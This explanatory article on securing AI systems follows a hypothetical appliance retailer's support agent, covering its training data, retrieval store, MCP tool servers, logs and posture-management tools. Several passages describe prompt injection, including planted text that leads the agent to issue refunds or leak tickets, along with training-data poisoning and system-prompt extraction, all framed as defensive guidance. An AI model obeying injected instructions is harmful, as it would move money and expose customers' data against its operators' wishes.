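# Securing AI Models, Infrastructure, Agents and MCP Servers: Posture Management and Exposed Training Data

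## The parts of an AI system and how each can be left open

AI security posture management is the continuing work of listing an organisation's AI systems, checking their settings and who can reach them, and closing whatever is open to the wrong people. Much of it resembles older security work, because AI systems run on the same file storage, databases, networks and user accounts as other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security programme. But a model adds parts that need their own checks: the data it learned from, the file that holds it, the documents it reads before it answers and, increasingly, the actions it can take.

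A hypothetical company that sells kitchen appliances online runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions from the company's manuals and policies, and it has separate tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. The company's engineers built it by downloading a general-purpose language model from a public repository and training the model further on several years of support conversations. They run this model on a model-hosting service rented from a cloud provider.

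### Identities, secrets and permissions

When a request reaches any of these parts, authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A support clerk who signs in with her password and a code from her phone has passed authentication, but authorisation determines whether she may export the whole customer database. Either check can be missing. A database that accepts requests from anyone has no authentication. One that requires a login but lets every employee read every table has authentication but very weak authorisation, which a tester who looks only for a login page will miss.

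Most callers in the support assistant are programs. The job that copies old tickets into storage, the website's back end and the agent each have a service identity, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. A program usually identifies itself with a secret, such as a password, API key or token, that grants access to whoever holds it. A thief who copies the refund tool's key can therefore pass the payment provider's checks and appear in its logs as the refund tool. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share one key among several agents or protect them poorly.

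Least privilege limits damage by giving each account, human or software, only the permissions its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the counter-example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An attacker can also keep using an approval that should have expired hours earlier if the system checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up.

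### Following the data

A nightly job exports closed tickets from the company's helpdesk system to a storage bucket, a kind of cloud folder that programs reach over the network. The tickets contain names, addresses, order numbers and complaints, and occasionally a password or card number that a customer pasted in. Only the export job needs to write to the bucket, and only the training job needs to read from it. If the bucket is publicly readable, an outsider can get all of this data without using the assistant.

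Anyone with write access to the same bucket can change how the model behaves by altering the examples it learns its rules from. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US intelligence agency NSA, points out this danger and recommends two ways to detect tampering, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file does) and digital signatures on each revision.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), training usually starts with pre-training on very large collections of data, which gives a model general abilities, followed by fine-tuning, which adapts it to a specific use. The appliance company did only the fine-tuning. Its training job runs on rented machines with expensive chips, under a service identity that can read the tickets and write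 the finished weights to a second bucket. The engineers' scripts are stored nearby, and some have keys typed into them.

An outsider who gets into this environment can use the machines at the company's expense, collect the keys or copy the weights. If the weights are copied, the company can lose more than its engineering work. A model can memorise and reproduce particular pieces of its training data, so whoever has the file may have some of the tickets as well. NIST adds that attackers who know a model's weights can launch more powerful attacks on it. Someone who can overwrite the file can substitute a different model. In its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, requires whoever serves the model to verify its integrity when it loads and while it runs.

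The company's returns policy changes too often to train into the model, so for each question the application looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages come from a retrieval store, here a database that holds each passage as a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. An indexing job writes to the store, and the assistant reads from it.

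Suppose somebody also loads resolved tickets into the store because they contain good answers. The assistant reads the store under one service identity for every customer, so the database has no record of which customer is asking. The application has to filter out other people's tickets before the passages reach the model, since anything in the model's input may turn up in its answer. An outsider who can connect directly to the database can bypass the filter and download everything. One who can write to the database can use it for prompt injection by adding text for the model to read.

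The website's back end reaches the model through an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns generated text. It uses an API key and sends the customer's question, the retrieved passages and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits. No other program needs access. If the endpoint accepts requests without a key, strangers can run their own work on it at the company's expense and question the model without the website's filters. They can also try to get the model to reveal the system prompt, which matters more if the prompt contains an internal address or a key. Copying the model by questioning it is harder. According to NIST, exact extraction is impossible, and even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general, although researchers have developed several techniques for partial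 extraction.

Tools make the support assistant an agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions. The model's output triggers a tool, the tool's result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The assistant connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The AI application, here the support assistant, is called the MCP host. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, enforces consent and security rules, and creates a client, or connector, for each server. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across the internet, and each client connects to exactly one server. The appliance company uses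 three servers. Its own engineers wrote the orders server, its payment provider runs the refunds server, and the email server is an open-source package.

When a customer reports a broken kettle, the model calls the order server, which uses its own credentials to fetch the order from the database and returns the details. The model then requests a refund. The customer never logs in to the payment system, and the payment provider receives only a request with the assistant's permissions, so an earlier check has to establish that this person bought this kettle. Security engineers call it a "confused deputy" when a caller with few permissions gets a program with many to act for them. An open refund server is worse, because an outsider can send money without going through the assistant. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that MCP leaves authentication optional and that many implementations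 omit it. Even read-only access to the agent's configuration could be valuable to an attacker if it exposes the keys for the order database, the payment account and the mail system.

Investigators need a thorough log of each conversation, and CoSAI asks for it to include the agent's identity, each tool call with its parameters, and any attempt to cross a boundary. A log that also keeps the text of the conversation will contain the customer's question, passages from the retrieval store, order details and the answer. More people may read it than read any of the original sources, since developers want it for debugging and managers for quality checks. The NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, which here means guarding the log as closely as the order database. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against giving the agent write access to the log. With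 that access, someone who hijacks the agent could erase the evidence. If the company fine-tunes a later model on these conversations, the log becomes training data, and anyone who can edit it can influence that model.

### Four kinds of fault

Suppose the payment provider reports that refunds went to people who never bought anything. Several faults could have caused this loss, and the company will look in a different place for each.

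The cause may be a misconfiguration, a setting that gives more access than its owner intended. For example, an engineer may have switched off the login on the refund server during a test and forgotten to switch it back on. The software is still working as designed. Reviewers find such faults by comparing the settings with what the owner intended, or by trying the address from outside. They can often correct a fault in minutes, but the next deployment can bring it back.

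A software vulnerability is a mistake in the code, and correct settings do not remove it. The refund server might require a login but have a bug that lets a malformed request skip the check. A team looks for vulnerabilities by comparing the software versions it runs against published lists of known flaws and by testing its own code. It fixes them with patches. Until a patch exists, the team can restrict who can reach the server or take it offline.

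The problem may also have come from a compromised supplier. Someone who took over the open-source email project could have added code that copies every key on the machine, including the one for refunds. A settings review will not reveal this, and a list of known flaws will include it only after someone else has discovered and reported it. The company has to check where the component came from, whether its hash or signature matches the publisher's, and what it does when it runs. A matching signature proves little if the attacker controlled the publisher's account. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends an approved list of tools and versions, and warns of "squatting", where attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. After removing the component, the company must also replace every secret the component could read, because the attacker still has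 the copies.

The assistant may also have issued the refunds because it followed instructions in text it read, even though every setting was right and every package was clean and current. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, which the model then follows against the wishes of its user or developer. NIST separates the direct form, in which an attacker types the instructions into the assistant, from the indirect form, in which the attacker plants them in a document, web page or other source that the assistant reads later. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and overrides the developer's wishes. Prompt injection works because data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that sends commands to a database through an ordinary input form.

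Testers look for prompt injection by giving the assistant hostile text and watching which tools it calls. Input filters help only partly, so much of the fix is limiting the model's permissions. For example, if a refund tool requires a clerk's approval above a set amount, an injected instruction can do much less.

### What the cloud provider looks after

The company rents much of this system, but its contract does not transfer all the risk to the provider. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning their data, encryption choices and permissions. The division depends on the service, so customers must patch the operating system of a bare virtual machine they rent. With rented storage, Amazon manages the operating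 system, but customers still decide who can read the files.

Microsoft applies the same idea to AI and recommends that organisations start with finished applications, which leave the customer the least to secure. Microsoft sells such applications, so the advice suits its business, but the reasoning holds because a company that builds less has fewer parts to leave open. A company that uses finished applications also sees less of what happens inside them.

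CoSAI divides the responsibility more finely, down to the pieces of text that reach the model.

| Text that reaches the model | Rented servers | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved passages | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Instructions for calling tools | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
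| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The appliance company uses a managed platform for its model but built the agent itself, so it is also responsible for the tool instructions. The "shared" entry is the main concern because CoSAI's own principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. A shared layer meets that principle only after someone has split it into individual settings and assigned each to a named party.

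In its worked example, which is close to the appliance company's case, a prompt injection gets past a support chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for keeping customers' processes separate. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having an incident response plan. The appliance company is both the developer and the deploying organisation.

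Hosting services do take on some duties that customers could not easily manage alone. On Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, the companies that made the models have no access to customers' prompts, answers or logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The same guidance tells customers to keep confidential information out of tags and name fields, because Amazon may use that text in billing or diagnostic logs. In AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon commits to responding to incidents in the service itself and leaves customers to handle those on their own side, such as the exposure of a bucket of support tickets that a customer has opened to the public.

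## What AI security posture management covers and what it misses

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) took most of its methods from two older practices for securing cloud settings and sensitive data. Its tools are therefore good at finding open storage buckets but much weaker on AI assistants that employees open in a browser.

### From cloud settings to AI systems

Cloud security posture management (CSPM) is the continuous checking of general cloud settings such as storage, networks and permissions. The market research firm Gartner coined the term, according to TechTarget's *cloud security posture management (CSPM)*. The security company Rapid7 (2019) gives an earlier name, cloud infrastructure security posture assessment. It links the change to the tools, which had mainly produced reports and were starting to automate some of the work. Gartner argued for buying them on the grounds that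 nearly all successful attacks on cloud services came from customers' misconfiguration, mismanagement and mistakes.

A tool that checks only settings can detect that a storage bucket is public, but not whether it holds product photos or home addresses. Data security posture management (DSPM) fills that gap by finding and classifying sensitive data and tracking who can access it. Gartner created the category in its 2022 Hype Cycle for Data Security, as Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management Category* (2022) reported. IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* calls DSPM "data first" because it starts from the data instead of the systems that hold it.

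The cloud security company Wiz launched a product under the name AI-SPM on November 16, 2023. Its launch post described developers and data scientists adding AI services without the security team's knowledge, a practice known as shadow AI. Wiz (2023) claimed that its cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP), a suite that combines several kinds of cloud security tools, was the first to include AI-SPM.

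Other companies had already sold parts of it. The start-up Cranium was mapping AI pipelines for security teams in April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI models security startup Cranium spun out of KPMG Studio* (2023). In July, Dig Security (2023) announced that its DSPM product could flag personal data moving into a bucket used for training, show which models had access to company data, and detect rented machines running a model or a vector database. Those features were a good part of what Wiz launched four months later, but Dig sold a data security product, not a CNAPP. On October 31, Palo Alto Networks (2023) announced a deal to add Dig's technology to its broader cloud platform, but it did not announce a finished feature.

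Rival platforms launched their versions after Wiz. Rapid7 (2023) announced AI security checks in December, without the AI-SPM label, and Orca Security (2024) announced AI-SPM under that name in March. Wiz's original claim therefore holds up if it is limited to CNAPPs. Wiz's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* now goes further and claims that the company coined the term, but the evidence for this is mostly Wiz's own word.

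Gartner named the two older categories but has been slower to adopt AI-SPM. In its forecast of spending on securing AI, Gartner (2026) names four segments: application security, usage control, governance platforms and gateways. AI-SPM is not among them, although an "other" category accounts for almost half of the $4.8 billion Gartner expects companies to spend in 2027.

### Four capabilities and a cycle

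Vendors' definitions converge on four capabilities, according to Kovrr's *AI Security Posture Management* (2026). Kovrr sells AI governance software and does not list the products it compared, but its four capabilities closely match those in Wiz's launch post.

A tool first has to discover the models and AI services in the company's cloud accounts. It records them in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of an AI system's models, datasets, software and services. It also traces which data reaches training, fine-tuning and retrieval. At the appliance company, the trace should connect the bucket of support tickets to the training job and to the model behind the website's assistant.

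Misconfiguration checks compare each asset's settings with a set of rules. Wiz's launch examples were an unencrypted model endpoint and a notebook (an interactive coding environment) with a public internet address. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* includes checks on whether an AI service uses a private network address and whether programs sign in with managed identities.

The remaining capability is attack path analysis, which looks for chains of weaknesses and permissions that lead from an entry point to something valuable. Wiz gives the example of a notebook on a machine that has an exploitable software flaw and access to sensitive data. One team might put the flaw in a long queue of patches, and another might consider the access normal for a data scientist, but the flaw and the access together give an outsider a route to the data. Microsoft divides its product a little differently.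 *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025), a post on the company's blog, lists discovery, vulnerability assessment, attack path analysis and security recommendations.

The work is a cycle of listing assets, checking them, ranking the faults, fixing them and checking again. Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)?* splits it into six phases in much the same order. Suppose the appliance company's first scan lists a test notebook the security team did not know about. The notebook has a public address, and its service identity can read the support tickets, so it ranks above a similar notebook that holds only made-up data. An engineer removes the address and the permission, and the next scan confirms both changes. Later scans continue to check for the address and the permission, because a new deployment may restore them.

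These checks need an approved state to compare against. Ready-made rules can flag a public endpoint, but only the company knows that its ticket bucket should have one writer and one reader. Kovrr argues that most discussion of AI-SPM omits this baseline. It suggests recording attributes that a tool can test, such as whether a system handles sensitive data, whether a person reviews its output and whether it is in production. The tool would then flag a live system that handles regulated data without human review, even if every setting were correct.

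### One exposed bucket, three reports

Suppose an engineer makes the ticket bucket publicly readable while moving files and forgets to make it private again. Teams following each of the three practices would describe the bucket differently and do different work in response.

| Practice | What it would report | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| CSPM | Anyone on the internet can read this bucket | Close public access |
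| DSPM | The bucket holds names, addresses and some card numbers, and anyone can read them | Remove the card numbers and work out whose data was exposed |
| AI-SPM | A fine-tuning job reads this bucket, and the resulting model answers customers on the website | Test the model for memorised tickets and decide whether to retrain it |

Closing the bucket does not remove what the model has already learned. Dig Security described deleting the model and training a new one as "the only real recourse" once a model has been trained on contaminated data. Retraining is expensive, so a warning is more useful before the next training run than after it.

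One product may produce all three reports. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* describes AI-SPM as a combination, adapted to AI, of CSPM, DSPM and entitlement management, which tracks the permissions of people and programs. Features also depend on the subscription. In December 2025, Microsoft included AI-SPM only in its paid CSPM plan, which cost $5.11 a month per billable resource. A customer on the free plan could learn that a bucket was public but not that a model had trained on its contents.

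### How the tools observe a system

Posture tools usually begin with the cloud provider's management interfaces, which let a program with read-only permission list buckets, endpoints, network addresses and service identities, along with their settings. This method covers many resources and is quick to set up, but it doesn't show what is running inside each machine. A rented server running a downloaded language model looks much like any other server of the same type. The tool can also scan only the accounts it has access to, so it will miss a project that an engineer started on a personal credit card.

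Some tools inspect a rented machine by copying its disk. Microsoft's scanner takes a snapshot, examines the operating system and files in an isolated environment in the same region, and deletes the copy, typically within minutes. It can find installed software, known vulnerabilities and plain-text secrets without slowing the machine down, but it cannot observe network traffic or prompts that exist only in memory.

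Snapshot scans also have gaps that matter for AI work. Microsoft's scans run once every 24 hours and cover only running machines. On Azure, the limit is six disks and 4 terabytes per machine, and the scanner does not support some fast disk types or the ZFS file system. A training machine with a very large dataset may exceed those limits, and one that exists for only a few hours may never be scanned.

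This access also creates some risk. On Amazon's cloud, the scanner's role can create and copy snapshots and change who can use them. An attacker who took over that role could copy the disks the scanner was meant to check, so the scanner belongs in the inventory too.

Code scanning catches some faults before deployment. Microsoft's tool reads the files that describe a cloud system's setup and looks for open services and excessive access. It also checks container images, the software packages that applications start from, for known flaws in AI libraries such as PyTorch and LangChain. But if an engineer changes a setting by hand after deployment, the code will still look correct.

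Logs show what a system has done. They can reveal that a forgotten model still receives requests, or that an apparently important one receives none. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* (2025) announced a feature that separates AI assets in use from idle ones. Logging helps only if someone turned it on beforehand, and many logs record that a request was made but not its text.

Monitoring software installed on a machine can watch programs as they run. Microsoft rates it best for real-time detection and recommends combining it with snapshot scans, which suit older systems where installation is impractical. Customers generally cannot install monitoring software on the machines behind a managed model service because the provider runs those machines.

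### Objections to the category

Vendors have shaped the term "AI security posture management" (AI-SPM) from the start. *LLM and Generative AI Security Solutions Landscape* (2024), a market guide from the security non-profit OWASP, calls it a new term "promoted by vendors & analysts". The guide's definitions appear in Torkura's *Emerging GenAI Security Solutions* (2024). DoControl complains in *What Is AI SPM?* (2026) that vendors define the term to fit what they already sell, and Obsidian Security counts four kinds of product under the label. Both companies are vendors with an interest in redrawing the category, but their complaint is easy to confirm by reading a few product pages.

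The analyst firm KuppingerCole argues more broadly that every posture product connects to an environment, compares it with policies and lists what is wrong, and that applying this process to another kind of asset does not create a new market. That description fits AI-SPM well, but a company may still need the AI-specific part, because a general cloud scanner may have no rule for a model endpoint and no record of which bucket held each model's training data. It therefore makes sense for a buyer to check whether an existing cloud tool already includes those rules before paying for another.

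Kovrr's main objection is that AI-SPM tools inherited cloud tools' assumption that an asset sits in an account the company owns and that a program can list it. An employee who pastes customer complaints into a public chatbot creates no such asset, and neither does a supplier that adds an AI feature to an application the company already uses. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* also covers online applications, but only those that somebody has connected. Microsoft's AI-SPM does not cover Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, which two other Microsoft products cover instead.

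Kovrr cites a Gartner prediction that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of company policy rather than malicious attacks. It concludes that cloud posture tools are built for the other 20%. This conclusion goes too far because an engineer who deploys an unapproved model in the company's own cloud account also breaks policy, and a posture tool can find that model. The prediction gives little indication of how much activity happens outside company cloud accounts.

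A more basic limit is that a posture check describes a system's state, not the series of actions an agent takes. The appliance company's assistant could pass every check and still be manipulated by a prompt injection. These products were also late to cover agents. In November 2025, Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* claimed that no major CNAPP had previously offered a dedicated view of them.

Defenders of posture management can reply that least privilege still limits what a misled model can do. Wiz makes this argument about service accounts with excessive access. Suppose the appliance company's engineers gave the assistant a file-search tool for a test, with permission to read the ticket bucket, and forgot to remove it. A malicious message could then extract other customers' tickets. If a posture check finds the permission and an engineer removes it, the same message may still mislead the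 model, but the assistant will not be able to read the bucket.

This reply is strong where the access is unnecessary, but weaker for refunds, because the assistant needs the refund tool to do its job. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit access control weaknesses and prompt injection. The forecast combines the two, so it doesn't show how many attacks tighter permissions alone would prevent.

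### Runtime filters and adversarial testing

A runtime filter examines requests as they happen. It may read the customer's message, the retrieved passages or the model's proposed tool call, and block anything that looks dangerous. In adversarial testing, people or programs attack the system to learn how it behaves. OWASP's guide lists both separately from AI-SPM, with firewalls and guardrails as the filters and automated benchmarking as a form of testing.

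The refund server shows why a company needs more than one of these. If the server has no login, a posture check can find the fault in its settings, but a filter on the assistant's conversations would miss an outsider who contacts the server directly. If the login works but a cleverly worded complaint gets the assistant to issue a refund, the settings will look fine. A tester might find that weakness before launch, and a filter might block the message when it arrives. Either can fail, because a tester tries only some attacks on one version of the system and a filter may not recognise new wording.

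Product descriptions often blur these differences. Cato Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* defines the practice as discovering, assessing, prioritising and fixing risks. Yet in SecurityWeek's *Will AI-SPM Become the Standard Security Layer for Safe AI Adoption?*, a Cato vice-president describes AI-SPM as inspecting traffic, cleaning up risky inputs and blocking unsafe ones. Palo Alto Networks also counts real-time blocking of data theft as AI-SPM. Anyone comparing such products should ask where the blocking takes place, because a tool that only reads settings and disk copies cannot stop a request in progress.

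## Building the inventory of models, data, agents and servers

A system that nobody has listed gets no posture checks, filters or adversarial tests. The appliance company's security team knows about the support assistant because customers use it every day, but it may not know about a marketing analyst's test model or an AI feature that the helpdesk supplier switched on last month.

### How common AI is in cloud accounts

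Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) draws on configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025. At least 81% used managed AI services, up from 74% in early 2025, and at least 90% hosted AI software themselves. At least 57% had software for running agents, and 80% had MCP servers.

Wiz, which belongs to Google according to SiliconANGLE (2026), sells tools for finding such systems, so it benefits when companies worry about what they have missed. It calls its figures lower bounds, which is fair for the environments it examined because a scanner counts only what it recognises. But companies whose accounts Wiz can scan may use more AI than others. The figures also measure presence rather than use, so a library left over from an abandoned experiment could count as much as a busy service. Wiz's web page for the report claims that 90% of companies run self-hosted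 models, but the report gives 90% for self-hosted software and only 63% for self-hosted models.

The evidence on blind spots is much thinner. Wiz's *AI Is Everywhere—But Security Teams Are Still Catching Up* reports a 2025 survey of 96 organisations in which 25% of respondents, or about 24, could not see which AI services were running in their environment. Even if Wiz had picked the respondents at random, the true share could be from about 16% to 34%. The survey also does not count respondents who wrongly believe that their list of AI services is complete.

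### Five searches and what each one misses

The appliance company's team starts with the managed AI services in its cloud accounts. It queries the provider's management interface for every model endpoint, fine-tuning job, agent and vector database in each region where the company could have created one. It should also check the bill, because a program can call a ready-made model on Amazon's Bedrock without creating anything the query would list, but Amazon still charges for the calls. This search misses accounts that the company has not connected and models that engineers run on ordinary rented machines.

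To find those models, the team searches disks and container images for model files, which are often large and have endings such as .safetensors or .gguf, and for software that serves them, such as Ollama and vLLM. A search by file name can miss a model packed into a supplier's program. Wiz found that 18% of the organisations that host models, or about one in nine of all the organisations in its data, have them only inside third-party software. A disk search also misses machines that no longer exist and laptops that the company does not manage.

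Code is the next place to look. The files that list a program's dependencies name any AI libraries it uses, and keys for AI services often begin with recognisable characters. MCP hosts usually keep a configuration file, often named something like mcp.json, that lists each server with the command or address for reaching it. If the search finds a key, the inventory should record its location but not the key itself, because anyone who can read the inventory could otherwise use the key.

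A code search overcounts because some of the code it finds never ran outside a test. It also misses automations that staff build without writing code, and configuration files that sit only on a developer's laptop. Missing those files matters because at least 80% of organisations in Wiz's data had AI extensions in their developers' code editors. Individual engineers often install the less common coding assistants themselves.

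Network logs can show which machines contact outside AI services. Identity logs can show which staff have signed in to those services with a work account or connected them to company data through OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access through tokens. A salesperson who lets an AI note-taker read her calendar will appear in the identity logs even if she never installed anything. Network logs will miss a phone on a mobile connection and a model that runs entirely on a laptop. If the company keeps its logs for only 30 days, it can also miss a forecasting job that runs once a quarter.

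AI inside business software runs on the supplier's machines, so the team has to ask each supplier which AI features are on for its account, what data they read, which other companies receive that data and whether anyone trains on it. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) proposes that contracts require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer such questions. Without a clause like that, a small customer may get only a link to a marketing page. Answers can also go out of date, so the contract should require notice before a supplier turns on a new feature.

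The helpdesk supplier might reply, for example, that a summarising feature has been reading every ticket since October. No other search would have found the feature, because it runs outside the company's accounts, code and network.

The five searches will list some assets more than once. For example, the support model may appear as an endpoint in the cloud scan, a repository in the code scan and a service identity in the logs. The team needs to merge these entries. Addresses and identities are better than names for matching them, because people choose names freely and change them.

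### One record for each asset

A useful record lets somebody who has never seen the system judge how serious a fault in it would be and whom to call. The appliance company might fill in four of its records like this:

| Field | Fine-tuned model | Ticket bucket | Support assistant | Refunds server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of machine learning | Helpdesk manager | Head of online support | Payments manager |
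| Data used | Support tickets | Names, addresses, complaints, some card numbers | Customer questions, manuals, order details | Order numbers and amounts |
| Identity | Website's back end may call it | Export job writes, training job reads | Assistant's own service identity | Accepts the assistant's key |
| Network exposure | Private endpoint | Private | Public, through the website | Public address, login required |
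| Tools | None | None | Orders, refunds, email, file search | Issue a refund |
| Version | Hash of the weights, October training run | Export of 14 October | Release 3.2 | Withheld by the provider |
| Last seen | 4 December, access log | 4 December, cloud scan | 4 December, access log | 2 December, assistant's log |

The owner should be someone who can decide to switch the system off. The payment provider runs the refunds server, but the payments manager at the appliance company owns the connection to it. If nobody will accept ownership of an asset, that is itself a finding.

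The assistant's entry still lists the file-search tool left over from a test, which is not one of the three tools in the approved design. The "last seen" field needs a source as well as a date, because a cloud scan shows only that an endpoint exists, not that anything has called it, as an access log would.

### AI bills of materials

An inventory record describes an asset as the company runs it, while an AI bill of materials lists the asset's parts. The list is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in one of those parts. If researchers report malicious code in a popular model, the company can search its bills of materials for that model instead of asking every team whether they use it.

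The two widely used SBOM formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that programs can process, so the appliance company can use whichever its tools already produce.

OWASP's CycloneDX first supported AI models in version 1.5, in June 2023. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* gives a sample entry for Qwen-7B, a language model that Alibaba Cloud built and the model-sharing site Hugging Face distributes. The entry lists the developer and the distributor in separate fields, which helps if a distributor's copy differs from the original. It identifies the version by a commit hash, a fingerprint of one exact state of the files, because many models lack the numbered releases of ordinary software.

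SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, stores its records as a graph in which labelled links connect models, datasets, software and suppliers. SPDX opened version 3.1 for review in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes updated sections for AI and datasets, a new section for cloud services and an increase from 59 to 76 link types.

A format determines how to record facts, but someone still has to decide which facts to require. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 fields in seven groups, including the data flow between a system's parts, each dataset's sensitivity and a hash of each model. The working group calls the 50 fields "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory.

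Friedman and Leiserson object that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter core, mainly the name, version, supplier, origin, licence and fingerprint of each model and dataset. Their objections matter most to a buyer comparing two suppliers. A company describing its own systems can still use the G7 list as a checklist, although it has no separate field for the internal owner, the service identity or the date when someone last saw the system running.

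Some inventory entries will stay empty whatever the format. Friedman and Leiserson point out that makers of the largest commercial models often treat their training data as a trade secret. CISA asks authors to state whether they do not know a fact or are withholding it. A buyer can then see whether the supplier has an answer to press for.

A bill of materials describes a system as it was when the bill was made. CISA asks for a new one with every build or release, and for a field that records the stage of development at which the author produced it. But much of the support assistant changes without a build. The indexing job adds passages to the retrieval store, the payment provider can add a tool to the refunds server, and an administrator can widen the assistant's permissions. None of these changes alters the company's code, so its bill of materials would stay the same. Friedman and Leiserson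 accept this limit and name agents and MCP among the things that make it worse.

Data causes a similar problem. The ticket bucket grows every night, so a fingerprint of its contents is out of date by the next morning. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a time-stamped identifier for datasets that keep changing. To apply this, the company can save the exact export that each training run used and record its date.

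Standards bodies are only starting to cover agents. The G7 group considered a field for a system's autonomy and left it out, and Bennet lists security for agents as work for the next SPDX release candidate. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces a version for autumn 2026 that will record what an agent may do and what it has done. Someone will have to keep the record of what it has done up to date. In the meantime, the appliance company can produce a bill of materials at each release and compare it with the latest scans. If a scan shows a tool that the bill of materials doesn't list, either someone changed the system after release or the bill was wrong.

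### AI that staff use without approval

Employees who use AI without approval, such as a support clerk who pastes complaints into a public chatbot, are usually trying to get through their work. The logs described above show some of this use, and expense claims for subscriptions and lists of browser extensions on company laptops show more. An anonymous survey can also reveal use on personal phones, although people may understate what they do.

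How much privacy employees lose depends on how closely the company monitors them. A log of web addresses shows that somebody visited a chatbot, while a log of prompts also shows what she asked, which could concern a pregnancy, a debt or a dispute with her manager. Logging prompts also creates a new store of sensitive text that the company has to protect. Under the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for such monitoring, must tell staff about it and must assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. In Germany, works councils have a say in introducing systems that can monitor employees' behaviour.

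The company can learn a good deal without naming anyone. Weekly counts by department and service would show that the support team relies heavily on one chatbot, which is enough to start negotiating for an approved version. The company can restrict the use of individual records to cases with serious warning signs, such as a very large upload to an unknown service, and require a privacy officer's agreement before anyone opens them. However, it cannot tell from the counts alone whether a clerk is checking her spelling or pasting in customers' addresses.

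Wiz argues that unapproved AI is hardest to eliminate when developers have no clear route to approved tools. It offers no measurements to support this, but providing one is sensible and does not reduce staff privacy. Punishing everyone who appears in the logs would probably move the activity to personal phones, where their employer cannot see it.

### Estimating what the searches missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in another. The same arithmetic works with two scans of a company. Suppose a cloud scan finds 120 assets, a code scan finds 90, and 60 appear in both. The cloud scan has therefore found 60 of the code scan's 90, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of everything, its 120 assets are two-thirds of the total:

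120 × 90 / 60 = 180

Together, the two scans found 150 different assets (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 of the estimated 180 remain unseen. With counts of this size, chance alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 200, which would leave between 10 and 50 unseen.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one scan does not make an asset more likely to appear in the other. This is usually false in practice, because a production system tends to have a proper cloud account and code repository, while an analyst's experiment may have neither.

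If a company has 100 production systems and 100 experiments, and each of two scans finds 90% of the production systems but only 20% of the experiments, then each scan finds 110 assets. About 85 assets appear in both scans: 81 production systems and 4 experiments. The estimated total is 110 × 110 / 85, or about 142, and the scans together have found 135. The team would conclude that it had missed about 7 assets when it had missed 65. The large overlap makes each scan look thorough, but it comes almost entirely from the systems that were easy to find.

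Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the team misses that two entries describe the same asset, the overlap shrinks. In the earlier example, recognising only 45 of the 60 shared assets would raise the estimate from 180 to 240. The estimate also rises if the scans include code for systems that never ran, or if someone deletes assets between scans. The team should therefore run both scans in the same week, merge records that describe the same asset, and count only assets that both scans could have found.

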